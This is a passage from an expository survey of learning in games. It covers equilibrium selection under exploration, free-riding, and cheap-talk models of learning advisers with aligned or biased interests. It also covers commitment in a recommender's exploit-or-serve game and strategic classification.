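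Learners in more complex settings also end up in dominated equilibria. In *Learning Complex Teamwork Tasks Using a Given Sub-task Decomposition*, Fosong, Rahman and colleagues (2024) trained pairs of agents separately in attack and defence, then combined them into teams of four. The teams played a simple ball game with 11 positions, in which the players' joint action sets the probability that the ball moves towards the goal. At the position nearest the goal, the most likely joint action was suboptimal in 54% of 48 runs. In 58% of those cases, it was a Nash equilibrium worse for everyone than another equilibrium. Inadequate exploration was not the only possible cause, since Fosong and colleagues also found that agents forget skills during the later training.

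### Sudden jumps between equilibria

Small changes in how much the players explore can have large and lasting effects. Suppose both players in the stag hunt above follow softmax with the same temperature. At a temperature of 0.27, they can settle in a state where each hunts stag about 95% of the time. At 0.28 this state no longer exists, and in the only remaining state each player hunts stag about once in 45,000 rounds. Lowering the temperature again does not return them to hunting stag, because they are now close to joint hare, which remains stable.

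In *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, Leonardos and Piliouras (2020) analyse such jumps in a smoothed version of Q-learning with softmax choice. They prove that play in potential games always settles, but where it settles can depend on the whole history of exploration as well as its final level.

In games with two players and two actions, the effect of exploration depends mainly on which equilibrium is *risk-dominant*. In a symmetric game, this is the equilibrium whose action earns more against a partner who chooses by coin toss. Against such a partner, hare earns 3 and stag earns 2, so joint hare is risk-dominant. Leonardos and Piliouras show that when both players prefer the same equilibrium, enough exploration by even one of them moves both to the risk-dominant equilibrium, and they stay there after exploration ends. In this stag hunt, that leaves them at the worse equilibrium.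 In another of their games, the players earn 1 each if both choose the first action, 1.5 and 1.8 if both choose the second, and nothing if their choices differ. Exploration helps in this game because the second equilibrium is both better and risk-dominant.

Leonardos and Piliouras prove that exploration in potential games can raise or lower both players' eventual payoffs by an arbitrarily large factor, depending on the game. They also simulated a game with ten actions per player and random payoffs, starting from 100 different points. Play first settled at various local optima, but after a period of heavy exploration, every run ended at the game's best outcome.

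The results are less predictable when the players prefer different equilibria. In one such game, when the first player temporarily explored more, the equilibrium they reached depended on when and how much the second player explored. A designer who controls only the system's exploration could not be sure of the outcome.

Risk dominance also matters for players who do not explore at random. *Inertial Coordination Games* (Koh, Li and Uzui, 2025) studies a large population whose members repeatedly choose between a safe action and a risky one. The risky action has a higher payoff if more people chose it in the previous round, and everyone gradually learns about an unknown part of that payoff. In the long run people choose the risk-dominant action if they learn slowly, which includes the ordinary case where they get one signal per round and every signal is equally informative. If they learn fast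 enough, the initial pattern of play can sustain itself. A new search feature that is useful only if others use it might therefore fail because early users learn about it slowly.

### Leaving exploration to others

When many users share one system, what it learns from one person's search can improve the answers for everyone, but only that person risks getting a worse answer during the trial. In the earlier example, the old answer has a success rate of 60% and the new one has an expected rate of 50%, so showing the new answer once lowers that user's expected payoff by 0.1. If the new answer succeeds, its expected success rate rises to 68% and the system keeps using it; otherwise, the system returns to the old answer. The trial therefore raises the expected success rate of the next search from 60% to 64%. A user with one more search to make would lose 0.1 and gain 0.04. If ten such users share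 the data, they gain 0.4 in total, so the trial benefits the group, but each user would prefer that someone else try the new answer first.

Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris analysed this free-rider problem in 1999, in a model where players see one another's past actions and rewards. According to Brânzei and Peres's summary, they also found an opposing encouragement effect, in which a player may explore more to prompt others to explore later.

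Competition between systems can make free-riding a problem even when users do not control exploration directly. *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab, 2022) models two platforms that share all their data and compete for users. Each platform chooses a learning algorithm, and then each user chooses a platform. The best algorithm for users as a group explores a lot. If both platforms used it, one could win users by exploring less, because its users would still benefit from the data that the other platform's users generate. In the paper's examples, every equilibrium in which both platforms use the same algorithm is therefore worse for users than what they could achieve by cooperating.

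The loss in these equilibria is limited if additional data never make an algorithm's recommendations worse for a user. Each user then does at least as well as a lone user with the best algorithm for one person. Keeping the data separate does not reliably solve the problem, because a platform with most of the users can retain them even if its algorithm is poor. Jagadeesan and colleagues show that the quality of service in that case can lie anywhere between the lone user's best result and the best result for the group.

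A system without competitors could require all users to see some untested answers. But it could not make them try new queries, and many poor equilibria in search persist because users do not try them. Each user who keeps to familiar queries leaves it to others to teach the system what unfamiliar ones mean.

How much people explore also depends on whether they care about one another's results. Brânzei and Peres compare two players who choose repeatedly between a known action and an uncertain one, and who see each other's choices but not each other's rewards. Players who maximise their combined reward explore in some cases where a lone player would not. Players who each want to beat the other explore less than a lone player, because the opponent can copy a discovery. Players who care only about their own rewards can still learn from each other's choices, and in a range of cases each does better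 than a lone player would.

### Rules that find the best outcome

Some learning rules lead players to the outcome with the highest total payoff, even though each player sees only its own actions and payoffs. Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, examine a well-known rule of this kind, which Jason Marden, Peyton Young and Lucy Pao published in 2014. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and a small number ε controls exploration. Each player has a usual action, a usual payoff and a "mood", which is a label for one of two modes:

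- A *content* player repeats the usual action, but with probability ε^c tries another one. The constant c must be at least as large as the number of players.
- If a content player tries another action, or if the usual action brings a different payoff u, the player accepts the new action and payoff as usual with probability ε^(1 − u). Otherwise the player becomes discontent.
- A *discontent* player chooses at random in every round, and becomes content with the action and payoff u of that round with probability ε^(1 − u).

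High payoffs make a player more likely to settle. The probability that all players settle at once is the product of their individual probabilities, so the outcome with the highest total payoff is the most likely. The table applies this to a two-player, two-action example from Shah and Marden with ε = 0.01.

| Outcome | Payoffs | Total | Chance that both settle when they reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
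| Both choose A | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.0 | 1 in 100 |
| One chooses A, the other B | 0 and 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 in 251 |
| Both choose B | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 in 1,585 |

As ε approaches zero, the players spend nearly all their time at the outcome where both choose A. This is not a Nash equilibrium, since either player could earn 0.8 by switching to B. Under the rule, such a switch does not last, because it lowers the other player's payoff, which makes that player discontent and restarts the search.

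The rule can be very slow. With ε = 0.01 and two players, c is at least 2, so a content player tries another action at most once in 10,000 rounds. At this setting, the players are only about 2.5 times as likely to settle on both choosing A as on one particular mixed outcome. Raising this ratio to ten requires ε = 0.00001, and a content player then experiments once in ten billion rounds. Players who first settle on the wrong outcome may take about that long to leave it. The wait is longer with more players. With ten players and ε = 0.01, each one experiments at most once in 10²⁰ rounds.

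The guarantee also requires *interdependence*, which means that whatever actions the players are taking, any group of them can change the payoff of somebody outside the group by changing its own actions. The stag hunt above does not meet this condition, because a player who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the partner does. If the payoffs are scaled to fit the rule, the players spend nearly all their time at joint hare when ε is small. When one of two stag hunters experiments with hare, the other loses the stag and both usually become discontent, whereas a hare hunter who experiments with stag does not affect the other and usually returns to hare.

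Search also fails the condition if each full strategy counts as one action. When the system returns Michigan State for every query, changing the user's queries affects neither payoff, so the theorem does not apply to the situation where the university example gets stuck.

### One player who does not follow the rule

The rule also requires everyone to follow it, which users have no reason to do. Shah and Marden find that if one player acts at random instead, all the others remain discontent and never settle. If one player always chooses the same action, the others may settle on a poor outcome, even when that action is part of the best outcome. In the example above, if one player always chooses A, the other learns to choose B, and the total is 0.8 instead of 1.

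A self-interested player can do better, for example by running the same rule on distorted payoffs. Suppose the first player replaces a payoff of 0.8 with 0.9, 0.5 with 0.02 and 0.2 with 0.01. The rule then maximises the total calculated from these distorted figures, which is 0.9 when the first player chooses B and the second chooses A, but only 0.52 when both choose A. The first player's real payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the second player's falls to zero.

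Shah and Marden prove that no rule based only on a player's own past actions and payoffs can remove these weaknesses. No such rule can protect the best outcome in every interdependent game against a random or inflexible player. No such rule can both guarantee the highest total payoff in all these games and ensure that no player gains by switching to a different rule.

Some of this matters less when a system and a single user receive the same payoff. The user would then gain nothing by distorting the payoffs, and if the user never changed strategy, the system would learn its best response. A user who behaved randomly would still keep the system from settling. Even a consistent user would cause a similar problem, because the payoff varies between searches with the user's intent, and under the rule every change in payoff is a reason for discontent. Each round's payoff would have to be averaged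 over many searches, which would make the rule even slower.

Shah and Marden suggest that players may need to communicate or coordinate, because a player who sees only its own payoffs cannot tell when another player is not following the rule.

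## Theory and simulation: a learning adviser with aligned and misaligned interests

Calvano and colleagues compare aligned and misaligned incentives in their model of a learning adviser by changing only the bias b. When b is zero, the adviser usually settles just short of the best outcome. Once b passes a small threshold, the adviser keeps changing its messages, and in the simulations both sides benefit.

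### Cheap talk

Cheap talk means messages that have no direct effect on the sender's payoff and do not bind the sender. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model. An adviser knows the state x, such as the best price for a host's room on a scale from 0 to 1, and sends the user a message. The user, who doesn't know x, reads the message and chooses an action y. As in the rental example earlier, the user loses (y − x)² and the adviser loses (y − x − b)².

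For any bias b, there is what economists call a *babbling* equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information and the user ignores them. When b is zero, the best equilibrium is full revelation, in which the adviser sends a different message for each state.

Bias can make full revelation impossible. Suppose that b is 0.1 and that there are 21 equally likely states: 0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 1. If the user believed every message, the adviser would do best in state 0.30 by sending the message for 0.40. Vaguer messages can still work in equilibrium because exaggerating would then move the user's action too far. In the second row of the table, for example, the honest message in state 0.30 leads to an action of 0.20, and the next message up leads to 0.70. The adviser's ideal action is 0.40, which is closer to 0.20, so the adviser does better by sending the honest message.

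| Bias | Groups of states in the best equilibrium | User's actions | Share of the value of full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every state separate | The state itself | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0; 0.05 to 0.35; 0.40 to 1 | 0; 0.20; 0.70 | 73% |
| 0.2 | 0 to 0.10; 0.15 to 1 | 0.05; 0.575 | 37% |

Sobel and Crawford show that in equilibrium the adviser reveals only which interval the state lies in. Under further assumptions, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals, at least before the adviser learns the state. *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course slides by Wolitzky (2024), derives the interval lengths for a continuous, uniformly distributed state. Each interval must be longer than the one below it by four times the adviser's bias, so two intervals cannot fit if the bias is 0.25 or more.

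The adviser and the user agree about which equilibrium is better because their losses are squared. The user's best response to a message is the average of the states it could stand for, so the user's errors average to zero. The adviser's average loss is then the user's average loss plus b². More informative messages therefore reduce both average losses by the same amount, and the two sides conflict only within particular states. The adviser would gain from committing to tell the truth if it could, but without that commitment it gains by exaggerating as soon as the user believes it.

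### How the adviser learns

The adviser is a Q-learner that chooses messages by softmax, except in a small share ε of rounds, when it sends a random message. The user immediately best-responds to the adviser's current strategy but cannot tell whether a particular message was random. The user also does not try to influence what the adviser learns, which is a reasonable assumption for one host among thousands.

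Calvano and colleagues prove that if this adviser settles, it settles close to an equilibrium of the cheap-talk game, provided the final temperature and ε are small enough. Their main simulations have 21 states and 21 messages. The temperature falls to 0.0001 and ε is 0.001.

### Why babbling breaks down when interests are aligned

Let b be zero, and suppose that the adviser starts by sending all 21 messages equally often in every state. The user then chooses 0.5 every time. If the adviser by chance begins to send message A twice as often in state 1, the user's best response to A rises from 0.50 to 0.523. The adviser's loss from sending A then falls from 0.250 to 0.228 in state 1 and rises from 0.250 to 0.273 in state 0, so it learns to send A more often in state 1 and less often in state 0. Both changes make A a clearer sign of a high state, so the user's response to A rises further.

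Because the user reacts immediately, a small accident is enough for this adviser to establish a new meaning by itself. Two Roth–Erev learners, by contrast, must both try the new meaning in the same round.

### Which codes can last

Full revelation doesn't follow, however. Calvano and colleagues prove that for a small final temperature and ε, the adviser can settle near an equilibrium if and only if it has three properties:

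- **Connected groups.** If the adviser uses a message in two states, it also uses it in every state between them. Suppose it had one message for the two most extreme states and another for all the rest. The user would choose 0.5 after either message. Both messages would then earn the same in every state, so softmax would use them equally often everywhere, and the result would be babbling, which breaks down.
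- **A separate middle state.** The adviser never groups state 0.5 with any other state. When only random exploration produces a message, it is equally likely to come from any state, and the user responds with 0.5. That is ideal in the middle state, so the adviser learns to send spare messages there.
- **Neighbouring groups of similar size.** Their sizes differ by at most one state. Suppose that 0, 0.05 and 0.10 share a message and 0.15 has its own. In state 0.10, both messages miss by 0.05. If the adviser occasionally sends the second message there, the user's response to it moves towards 0.10 and the response to the first moves away. The adviser then switches completely, which leaves two groups of two.

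Some grouping passes all three tests. Suppose every state has its own message except 0.95 and 1, which share one. The user responds to the shared message with 0.975, so the adviser misses by only 0.025 in either state. The user responds to the one spare message with 0.5, so sending it in state 1 would miss by 0.5. Even if the adviser never used the spare message for the middle state, it would have to send it in about 2% of state 1 rounds to raise the user's response above 0.975. Through random exploration, the adviser sends it in only about 0.005% of them.

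The worst code that can last with 21 states has nine groups. The table shows the middle and upper groups, and the lower groups mirror the upper ones.

| States that share a meaning | User's action |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.60 and 0.65 | 0.625 |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 0.85 to 1 | 0.925 |

Calvano and colleagues measure welfare on a scale where 0 is the payoff without any information and 1 is the payoff under full revelation. The worst lasting code described above scores 0.980, so an adviser that settles cannot score noticeably lower. The guarantee improves as the states become finer, because the largest possible group grows only with the square root of the number of states. With 181 states, the worst lasting code scores 0.997, although its largest groups contain 13 states.

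These high scores depend partly on the squared loss, which penalises small errors very little. If codes are scored instead by how much of the uncertainty about the state (its entropy) the message removes, the worst code with 21 states scores only 0.68. The guarantee also relies on neighbouring states having similar ideal actions. In the university example, no answer lies halfway between Mississippi State and Michigan State, so when two intents share a message, the system fails completely whenever it picks the wrong one.

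### The simulations with aligned interests

Calvano and colleagues ran the learning process 1,000 times from babbling and 1,000 times from full revelation. Every run settled.

| Starting point | Lowest welfare | Median | Highest welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbling | 0.980 | 0.986 | 0.995 |
| Full revelation | 0.985 | 0.995 | 0.997 |

The lowest result equals the proved lower bound, so learners sometimes reach the worst lasting code. No run ended at full revelation, even if it began there. This is surprising at first, because full revelation has all three properties, so the adviser could have stayed there.

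### Why exploration rewards exaggeration

The adviser leaves full revelation because it explores heavily at the start. Suppose it sends the true message in 90% of rounds and a random message in the other 10%. A user who knows this moves each action a tenth of the way towards 0.5, so the message for 0.80 leads to an action of 0.77 and the message for 0.85 to one of 0.815. In state 0.80, the adviser now gets closer to its ideal action by exaggerating and sending the message for 0.85, even though it shares the user's interests.

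The incentive to exaggerate is strongest near the ends of the scale, where caution shifts the action most. In this example, the adviser benefits from exaggerating in state 0.95 once random messages exceed about 5% of the total. The threshold is about 8% in state 0.80 and a third in state 0.55. When the adviser exaggerates in state 0.95, it sends the message for 1, so that message begins to stand for both states. This fits the simulations, in which the large groups form near 0 and 1.

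The final exploration rate of 0.1% is far too low to have this effect. Calvano and colleagues attribute the grouping to the early rounds, when the temperature is high and messages are close to random. The groups that form then remain equilibria after exploration falls, so the adviser can get stuck in them. Wärneryd's argument that evolution leads to a perfect code does not apply to this kind of learner, because the argument assumes pure strategies.

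When the temperature falls very slowly to a very low level, the adviser nearly always reaches full revelation, even though slower cooling prolongs the noisy period. Calvano and colleagues report this from simulations without proving it, but their stability analysis suggests a reason. A group of states that shares several messages equally becomes unstable once the variance of its states exceeds about half the temperature. This happens when the temperature falls below about 0.18 for all 21 states together, and below about 0.001 for two neighbouring states.

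Large groups therefore split early and small ones late, but a group can split only while it has more than one message. Slow cooling probably helps because each split can finish, and the messages can spread across the new groups, before the next split begins. With fast cooling, some groups have only one message left by the time the temperature is low enough for them to split. High exploration prevents full revelation while it lasts, but lowering it gradually makes full revelation easier to reach.

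### Why the adviser never settles when interests are misaligned

With K states, a positive bias changes the adviser's incentives once it exceeds 1/(2(K − 1)), half the distance between neighbouring states. With 21 states, this threshold is 0.025. Below the threshold, the true message still leads to the action closest to the adviser's ideal. Calvano and colleagues prove that no equilibrium of the cheap-talk game is stable under this kind of learning when the bias is above the threshold.

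The best equilibrium at b = 0.1 shows why. It uses three messages and leaves 18 unused. Standard theory can sustain this equilibrium by assuming that the user treats an unused message like one of the three in use. But the learning adviser occasionally sends each message in every state, so the user responds to an unused message with an action of about 0.5. In state 0.40, the adviser's ideal action is 0.5, while the equilibrium message leads to 0.70. The adviser therefore learns to send an unused message in that state, and the equilibrium breaks down.

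The adviser could use all 21 messages by spreading them over the three groups. But groups that share several messages are unstable, just as they are when interests are aligned. The adviser can settle only near an equilibrium, and none is stable, so its strategy keeps changing for as long as it learns.

The simulations at b = 0.1 and b = 0.2 show a regular pattern, which Calvano and colleagues compare to an escalator:

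1. Above a cutoff, the adviser groups the states under one or more messages whose meaning stays the same. Below the cutoff, it reveals the state almost exactly.
2. In each state below the cutoff, the adviser gains by sending the message of a higher state, and it gradually learns to do so.
3. The borrowed message now also stands for a lower state, so the user responds to it with a lower action. In the state that first used it, the adviser moves on to a higher message.
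4. The message for the lowest state falls out of use. Only random exploration still produces it, so the user's response to it drifts towards 0.5.
5. The adviser begins to use that message in states near the middle, and the process repeats.

### Why the cycle is better than the equilibria

At both bias levels, the adviser and the user get higher average payoffs than in the best static equilibrium. That equilibrium captures 73% of the value of full information at b = 0.1 and 37% at b = 0.2. Calvano and colleagues calculated the payoffs from the adviser's final strategy in each of 1,000 runs of 10 million rounds. Both sides gain because the changing code is closer to full revelation, and with squared losses more information helps them equally.

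The adviser's slow learning seems to make this possible. At any moment it could gain by exaggerating in some states, so its strategy is not a best response. But it discovers the gain only by trial and error, and the user adjusts as soon as the strategy changes. Until the adviser has learned to exaggerate, the user can rely on its current code almost as if the adviser had committed to it. Calvano and colleagues conclude that a designer who could calculate the best equilibrium would still do better to let the algorithm choose the messages.

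Earlier work had shown that two sides with different interests can do better than the best cheap-talk equilibrium. In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) add communication errors, so that with some probability the user receives a random message instead of the one sent. With squared losses and a uniform state, a small amount of noise can raise welfare at almost every level of bias. They trace the idea to Roger Myerson's example of a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. The sender releases it in just one of two states, so a recipient who sees no pigeon cannot tell whether it got lost or was never sent. This uncertainty makes communication possible in a case where it would fail if the pigeon always arrived.

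An adviser that explores adds the same kind of noise. But noise alone does not explain the cycling adviser's results. Blume and colleagues study equilibria of the noisy game, and the cycling adviser is never in equilibrium because it could always gain by changing its strategy.

### Slow cooling now does harm

When b is positive, the adviser's final payoff eventually falls as cooling becomes slower. The user's payoff must fall too, because the adviser's average loss always equals the user's plus b². Calvano and colleagues do not explain why this happens, but longer exploration may give the adviser more time to find profitable exaggerations, which enlarge the groups at the top of the scale. They plot the payoffs on a scale that runs from the lowest to the highest result, which shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

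Slow cooling can lead to full revelation if the adviser's incentives match the user's, but it lowers both sides' payoffs if they don't, and the designer may not know which case applies. With 21 states and aligned interests, an adviser that settles already achieves at least 98% of the available welfare, so slower cooling can add at most two percentage points. Calvano and colleagues suggest that even a very patient designer may prefer to cool faster.

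### When the user learns too

*Cheap Talking Algorithms* (Condorelli and Furlan, 2023) simulates an adviser and a user who are both softmax learners with the same learning rate. The user has to discover by trial what each message is worth. There are six states, six messages and 11 possible actions. Condorelli and Furlan tested 101 levels of bias between 0 and 0.5, with 1,000 runs at each, and let the temperature fall towards zero.

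Every run settled, even with a large bias, and most reached an equilibrium exactly. In the rest, neither side could have gained more than about 0.00085 on average by changing its strategy. The messages became less informative as the bias grew, and when the bias is above 0.3, babbling is the only equilibrium.

At biases between 0.1 and 0.3, the learners reached either the best equilibrium or the second best, which can be much worse for the user. At b = 0.12, the best equilibrium divides the six states into groups of one, two and three and gives the user 86% of the value of full information. The second best has groups of two and four and gives 69%. The learners tend to reach the second best at biases where the adviser is almost indifferent between the two, even though the user does worse under it.

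The clearest case of a suboptimal equilibrium occurs at a smaller bias. With only six states, full revelation remains an equilibrium up to b = 0.1, and both sides prefer it, but the learners reach it only when the bias is close to zero. By about b = 0.05, they settle on the groups of one, two and three instead.

Condorelli and Furlan varied the cooling rate so that runs took between about 200,000 and 3.2 million rounds to settle. With slower cooling, the two sides explored for longer and came closer to the best equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues found the opposite for a biased adviser.

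Permanent exploration may explain much of the disagreement. The instability proof depends on the adviser occasionally sending every message, forever, because this keeps the user's response to otherwise unused messages near 0.5. When exploration dies out, the user's response to an unused message stays wherever it last was. An equilibrium can then last if that response gives the adviser no reason to send the message again. Condorelli and Furlan observe that learners with more messages than they need stop using the extra ones for this reason.

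The users also adapt at different speeds. In Condorelli and Furlan's design, the user and the adviser learn at the same rate. Calvano and colleagues start with a user who knows the adviser's strategy, but they extend their proofs to a user who learns, provided that the user eventually adapts much faster than the adviser. Whether the user learns the strategy or already knows it therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Neither paper varies exploration and the user's speed separately, so it remains unclear which of them stops the cycle. Running Condorelli and Furlan's design with a small, permanent ε would help answer this.

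### How far the results reach

The welfare results for the cycle assume that the user always knows what the messages currently mean. But a host on a rental platform sees only a few suggestions a day and learns the best price slowly, if at all. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that a user who adapts more slowly than the adviser would receive less information. The adviser would overcorrect because it would be responding to habits the user was already giving up, and the cycles might widen or collapse into babbling. They have not simulated this case, which may be common, since a platform can update its algorithm faster than people notice the change.

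Condorelli and Furlan offer some evidence that a user can get a lower payoff by listening to the adviser than by ignoring every message. This happened in one variation, where low states were more likely than high ones, and the adviser did better than under babbling. A user who best-responds at once cannot lose in this way, because ignoring the messages is always an option. Condorelli and Furlan have no firm explanation, but suspect that the loss arises because the user sometimes has several equally good actions.

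Squared losses also matter because they ensure that both sides gain on average from more information. Wolitzky describes advisers whose payoff depends only on the user's action, such as a seller who earns the same from a sale whatever the product is worth to the buyer. Some of these advisers do best by revealing nothing, so a more informative code would not benefit both sides.

The adviser's table of Q-learning estimates is another simplification. With 21 states and 21 messages, it has 441 entries, and the adviser learns each one separately. A real pricing system faces far more situations and has to generalise from one to another. Condorelli and Furlan found that behaviour was noisier with nine states than with six, because the same amount of exploration had to cover a larger table. Calvano and colleagues defend the table as a transparent benchmark and a building block of more complex methods.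 They also got similar results when they replaced softmax with epsilon-greedy choice.

Calvano and colleagues also ran simulations in which a share of users read a suggested price at face value, or in which the adviser incurred a small penalty for departing from the literal meaning. The same patterns appeared, and the adviser learned to use the literal vocabulary, which makes its advice easier for inexperienced users to follow. These results do not show that such users would keep up with a biased adviser whose meanings continually shift, and the researchers propose experiments with people to find out.

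## Theory: when the system and the user want different things

The biased adviser cycles endlessly, and in the simulations both sides gain from this. In other conflicts of interest, play quickly settles on one outcome even though both sides would prefer another. If the better outcome is not an equilibrium, the system cannot reach it just by learning its payoffs more accurately.

### Exploiting or serving

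Suppose an online shop's recommender can either serve its users by showing the products that suit them best, or exploit them by using their data to push the products with the highest margins. Users can share information about their tastes or withhold it. The table gives the system's payoff first and the user's second.

| | User withholds | User shares |
|---|---|---|
| System exploits | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
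| System serves | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

The system earns 1 more by exploiting than by serving, whatever the user does, so exploiting is a *dominant* strategy. A user who expects exploitation does best to withhold. In the only Nash equilibrium, therefore, the system exploits and the user withholds, with payoffs of 2 and 1. Both would prefer the payoffs of 3 and 2 from serving and sharing.

The players' interests in this game conflict only in part. *Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (2026) describes the same partial conflict in machine learning. The owner of a system may profit from a model biased in the owner's favour, but too much bias drives users away.

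In the example from Section 4.1, the better arrangement was also an equilibrium, so the system and the user would have stayed there once they found it. Here the system would leave the better outcome immediately, because exploiting a user who shares raises its payoff from 3 to 4. Exploration does not help, because neither side lacks information. If the system tries serving the user, it correctly learns that serving gives it a lower payoff.

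Heavy exploration can lead users to share, but only while it lasts. If the system serves at random in a fraction x of rounds, sharing earns the user 2x and withholding earns 1 − x, so the user shares once x exceeds 1/3. The system then records a payoff of 4 for exploiting and 3 for serving, so it exploits more as it explores less, and the user goes back to withholding.

### What commitment changes

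*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) analyses a game with the same structure. If the system can commit to serving before the user chooses, the user does best to share, and the payoffs are 3 and 2. The commitment works only if the user can see it and the system cannot withdraw it. An announcement alone is not enough, because the system would still gain 1 by going back on it, and the user would expect it to do so.

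The user cannot achieve the same by committing first. If the user commits to sharing, the system exploits them and they get 0. Committing to withhold gets them 1, the same as in the Nash equilibrium. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) explains why committing first does not help here. When the other player has only two actions and one is always worse, that player picks the better one whatever the leader does.

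Commitment does not necessarily help both sides, however. The system does better still by committing to serve only some of the time.

| Share of rounds in which the system serves | User's best response | System's payoff | User's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Withhold | 2 | 1 |
| Slightly more than 1/3 | Share | About 3.67 | About 0.67 |
| 1/2 | Share | 3.5 | 1 |
| All | Share | 3 | 2 |

If the system commits to serving just over a third of the time, the user shares but gets less than in the Nash equilibrium. The user can't recover the equilibrium payoff of 1 by withholding, because withholding yields 1 only when the system always exploits. Both sides gain from the commitment only if the system serves more than half the time. Regulators or users who ask a company to make such a commitment would therefore have reason to care about what it promises as well as whether it keeps the promise.

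The system's best partial commitment is also fragile. At exactly 1/3, sharing and withholding are equally good for the user, but withholding cuts the system's payoff from 3.67 to 1.67. In *Pure or Unstable*, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove that in almost all games, the leader has a single best commitment. If that commitment is random, the follower has another best reply that lowers the leader's payoff. If it is not random, the follower has only one best reply. A system could add a margin by serving 40% of the time, which lowers its own payoff only to 3.6. But users see individual recommendations, not probabilities, and could hardly distinguish 40% from 30% after 20 recommendations.

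A company can also commit by changing what its algorithm maximises. Suppose its designers add 2 to the recorded reward whenever the system serves. This raises the recorded reward for serving from 1 to 3 when users withhold and from 3 to 5 when they share, so the algorithm learns to serve. Once users respond by sharing, the company's real payoff is 3, more than the 2 it would get from an algorithm with accurate payoffs.

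In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) prove a general version of this. Each player reports their payoffs to a learning agent that plays for them. The agents minimise *regret*, which is how much less a player earns on average than the best fixed action would have earned against the same opposing play. If one player has a dominant strategy but would do better as a Stackelberg leader, that player gains by misreporting their payoffs to the agent. In one of their examples, both players misreport and end up better off than in the original equilibrium.

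Misreporting can also make both sides worse off. In another example, two competing firms each have a production cost of 1/2 per unit. Each gains by reporting a lower cost to its agent, which makes the agent produce more and pushes the rival to produce less. When both do this, they report 2/5, and each firm's profit falls from 1/36 to 1/50.

### Repetition and the threat of withholding

Without a binding commitment, the two sides can still sustain serving and sharing if they meet repeatedly and the system gives enough weight to later rounds. Let the discount factor δ be the value to the system today of a payoff of 1 in the next round. Suppose the user shares until the system first exploits, then withholds forever.

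If the system always serves, it earns 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. If it exploits now, it earns 4 in this round and 2 in every later one, which is worth 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ shows that serving is at least as good when

3 ≥ 4(1 − δ) + 2δ, or δ ≥ 1/2.

The user has no reason to deviate, because sharing is the best response to a system that serves. The user's threat to withhold is credible because withholding is the best response to a system that exploits. But it is still an equilibrium for the system to exploit and the user to withhold in every round, so a patient system makes the better outcome possible without guaranteeing it.

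The condition becomes much stricter if users are slow to notice exploitation. If they take k rounds to notice, the system earns 4 in each of those rounds, and the requirement becomes δᵏ ≥ 1/2. This means δ must be at least 0.933 for a delay of 10 rounds and at least 0.993 for 100. Forgiveness also weakens the threat. A user who withholds for two rounds and then shares again deters the system only if δ is at least 0.62.

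Many learning algorithms would not respond to the threat. Kolumbus and Nisan point out that regret-minimising agents neither try to reward or punish other players nor anticipate being rewarded or punished. The simple form of Q-learning introduced earlier has the same limitation because it treats each round as unrelated to the next. For such an algorithm, δ is effectively zero, however patient its owner may be. To learn that exploiting the user loses their trust, it would need a description of the situation that included how it had treated the user before.

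One user among thousands has little influence on a shared algorithm, as in the adviser model of Calvano and colleagues. To influence it, users would have to withhold together, or the system would have to respond to each of them separately.

### Who adapts faster

A player can also commit by rarely changing strategy. This gives the other player time to respond fully, which makes the slower player a Stackelberg leader. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues study this in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021), in settings where people alter their data to get a better prediction, as when loan applicants open credit cards to raise their credit scores. They prove that a company that updates its model much less often than people adapt can reach the equilibrium in which it leads. If the company updates much more often than people adapt, people lead, provided they learn how it reacts.

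Research on such settings usually assumes that the company leads, but Zrnic and colleagues show that both sides can do better when people lead. In a simplified version of their linear-regression example, a company predicts an outcome from one feature. The true outcome equals the original feature, which has mean 0 and variance 1. People can all raise the feature by up to 2 without changing the outcome, and the company multiplies the altered feature by a weight to predict the outcome.

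If everyone raises the feature by m, the weight with the lowest squared error is 1/(1 + m²), and predictions rise by m/(1 + m²). This gain is largest at m = 1. A larger shift makes the feature less reliable, and the company lowers its weight enough to reduce the gain.

| Who leads | Shift in the feature | Company's weight | Average gain in prediction | Company's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
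| People | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

If the company sets its weight first, people shift as far as they can, but they hold back when they move first because the company will react.

This example is weak because the company's formula has no constant term and everybody shifts by the same amount. With a constant term, the company could subtract the shift. Zrnic and colleagues also analyse logistic regression in which only people with negative labels shift, which a constant could not undo. Again, both sides do at least as well when people lead as when the company does, and in some simulations both do strictly better.

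The other weakness is that the model treats the whole population as one player. If everyone else shifts by 1, a single person who shifts by 2 gains 1 instead of 0.5, because one person's data hardly affects the weight. People would need a way to coordinate, as the Uber drivers whom Zrnic and colleagues mention reportedly did.

In the exploit/serve game, the opposite order works better. If the system reacts quickly, the user is the leader and gets only the Nash payoff. If the system changes slowly and measures each policy after users have adapted, serving earns 3 and exploiting earns 2. Measuring before users adapt gives the opposite result. If a company tests both policies for a day, before anyone has changed habits, exploiting earns 4 and serving earns 3 if users currently share, or 2 and 1 if they withhold, so exploiting wins the test either way.

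Even a slow system might not settle on full service. If it also tested partial service, it would learn to serve just over a third of the time, which is worse for users than the Nash equilibrium. Neither order of play is best in every game. Experiments are needed to find out how quickly people adapt in practice.

### Stable models and optimal models

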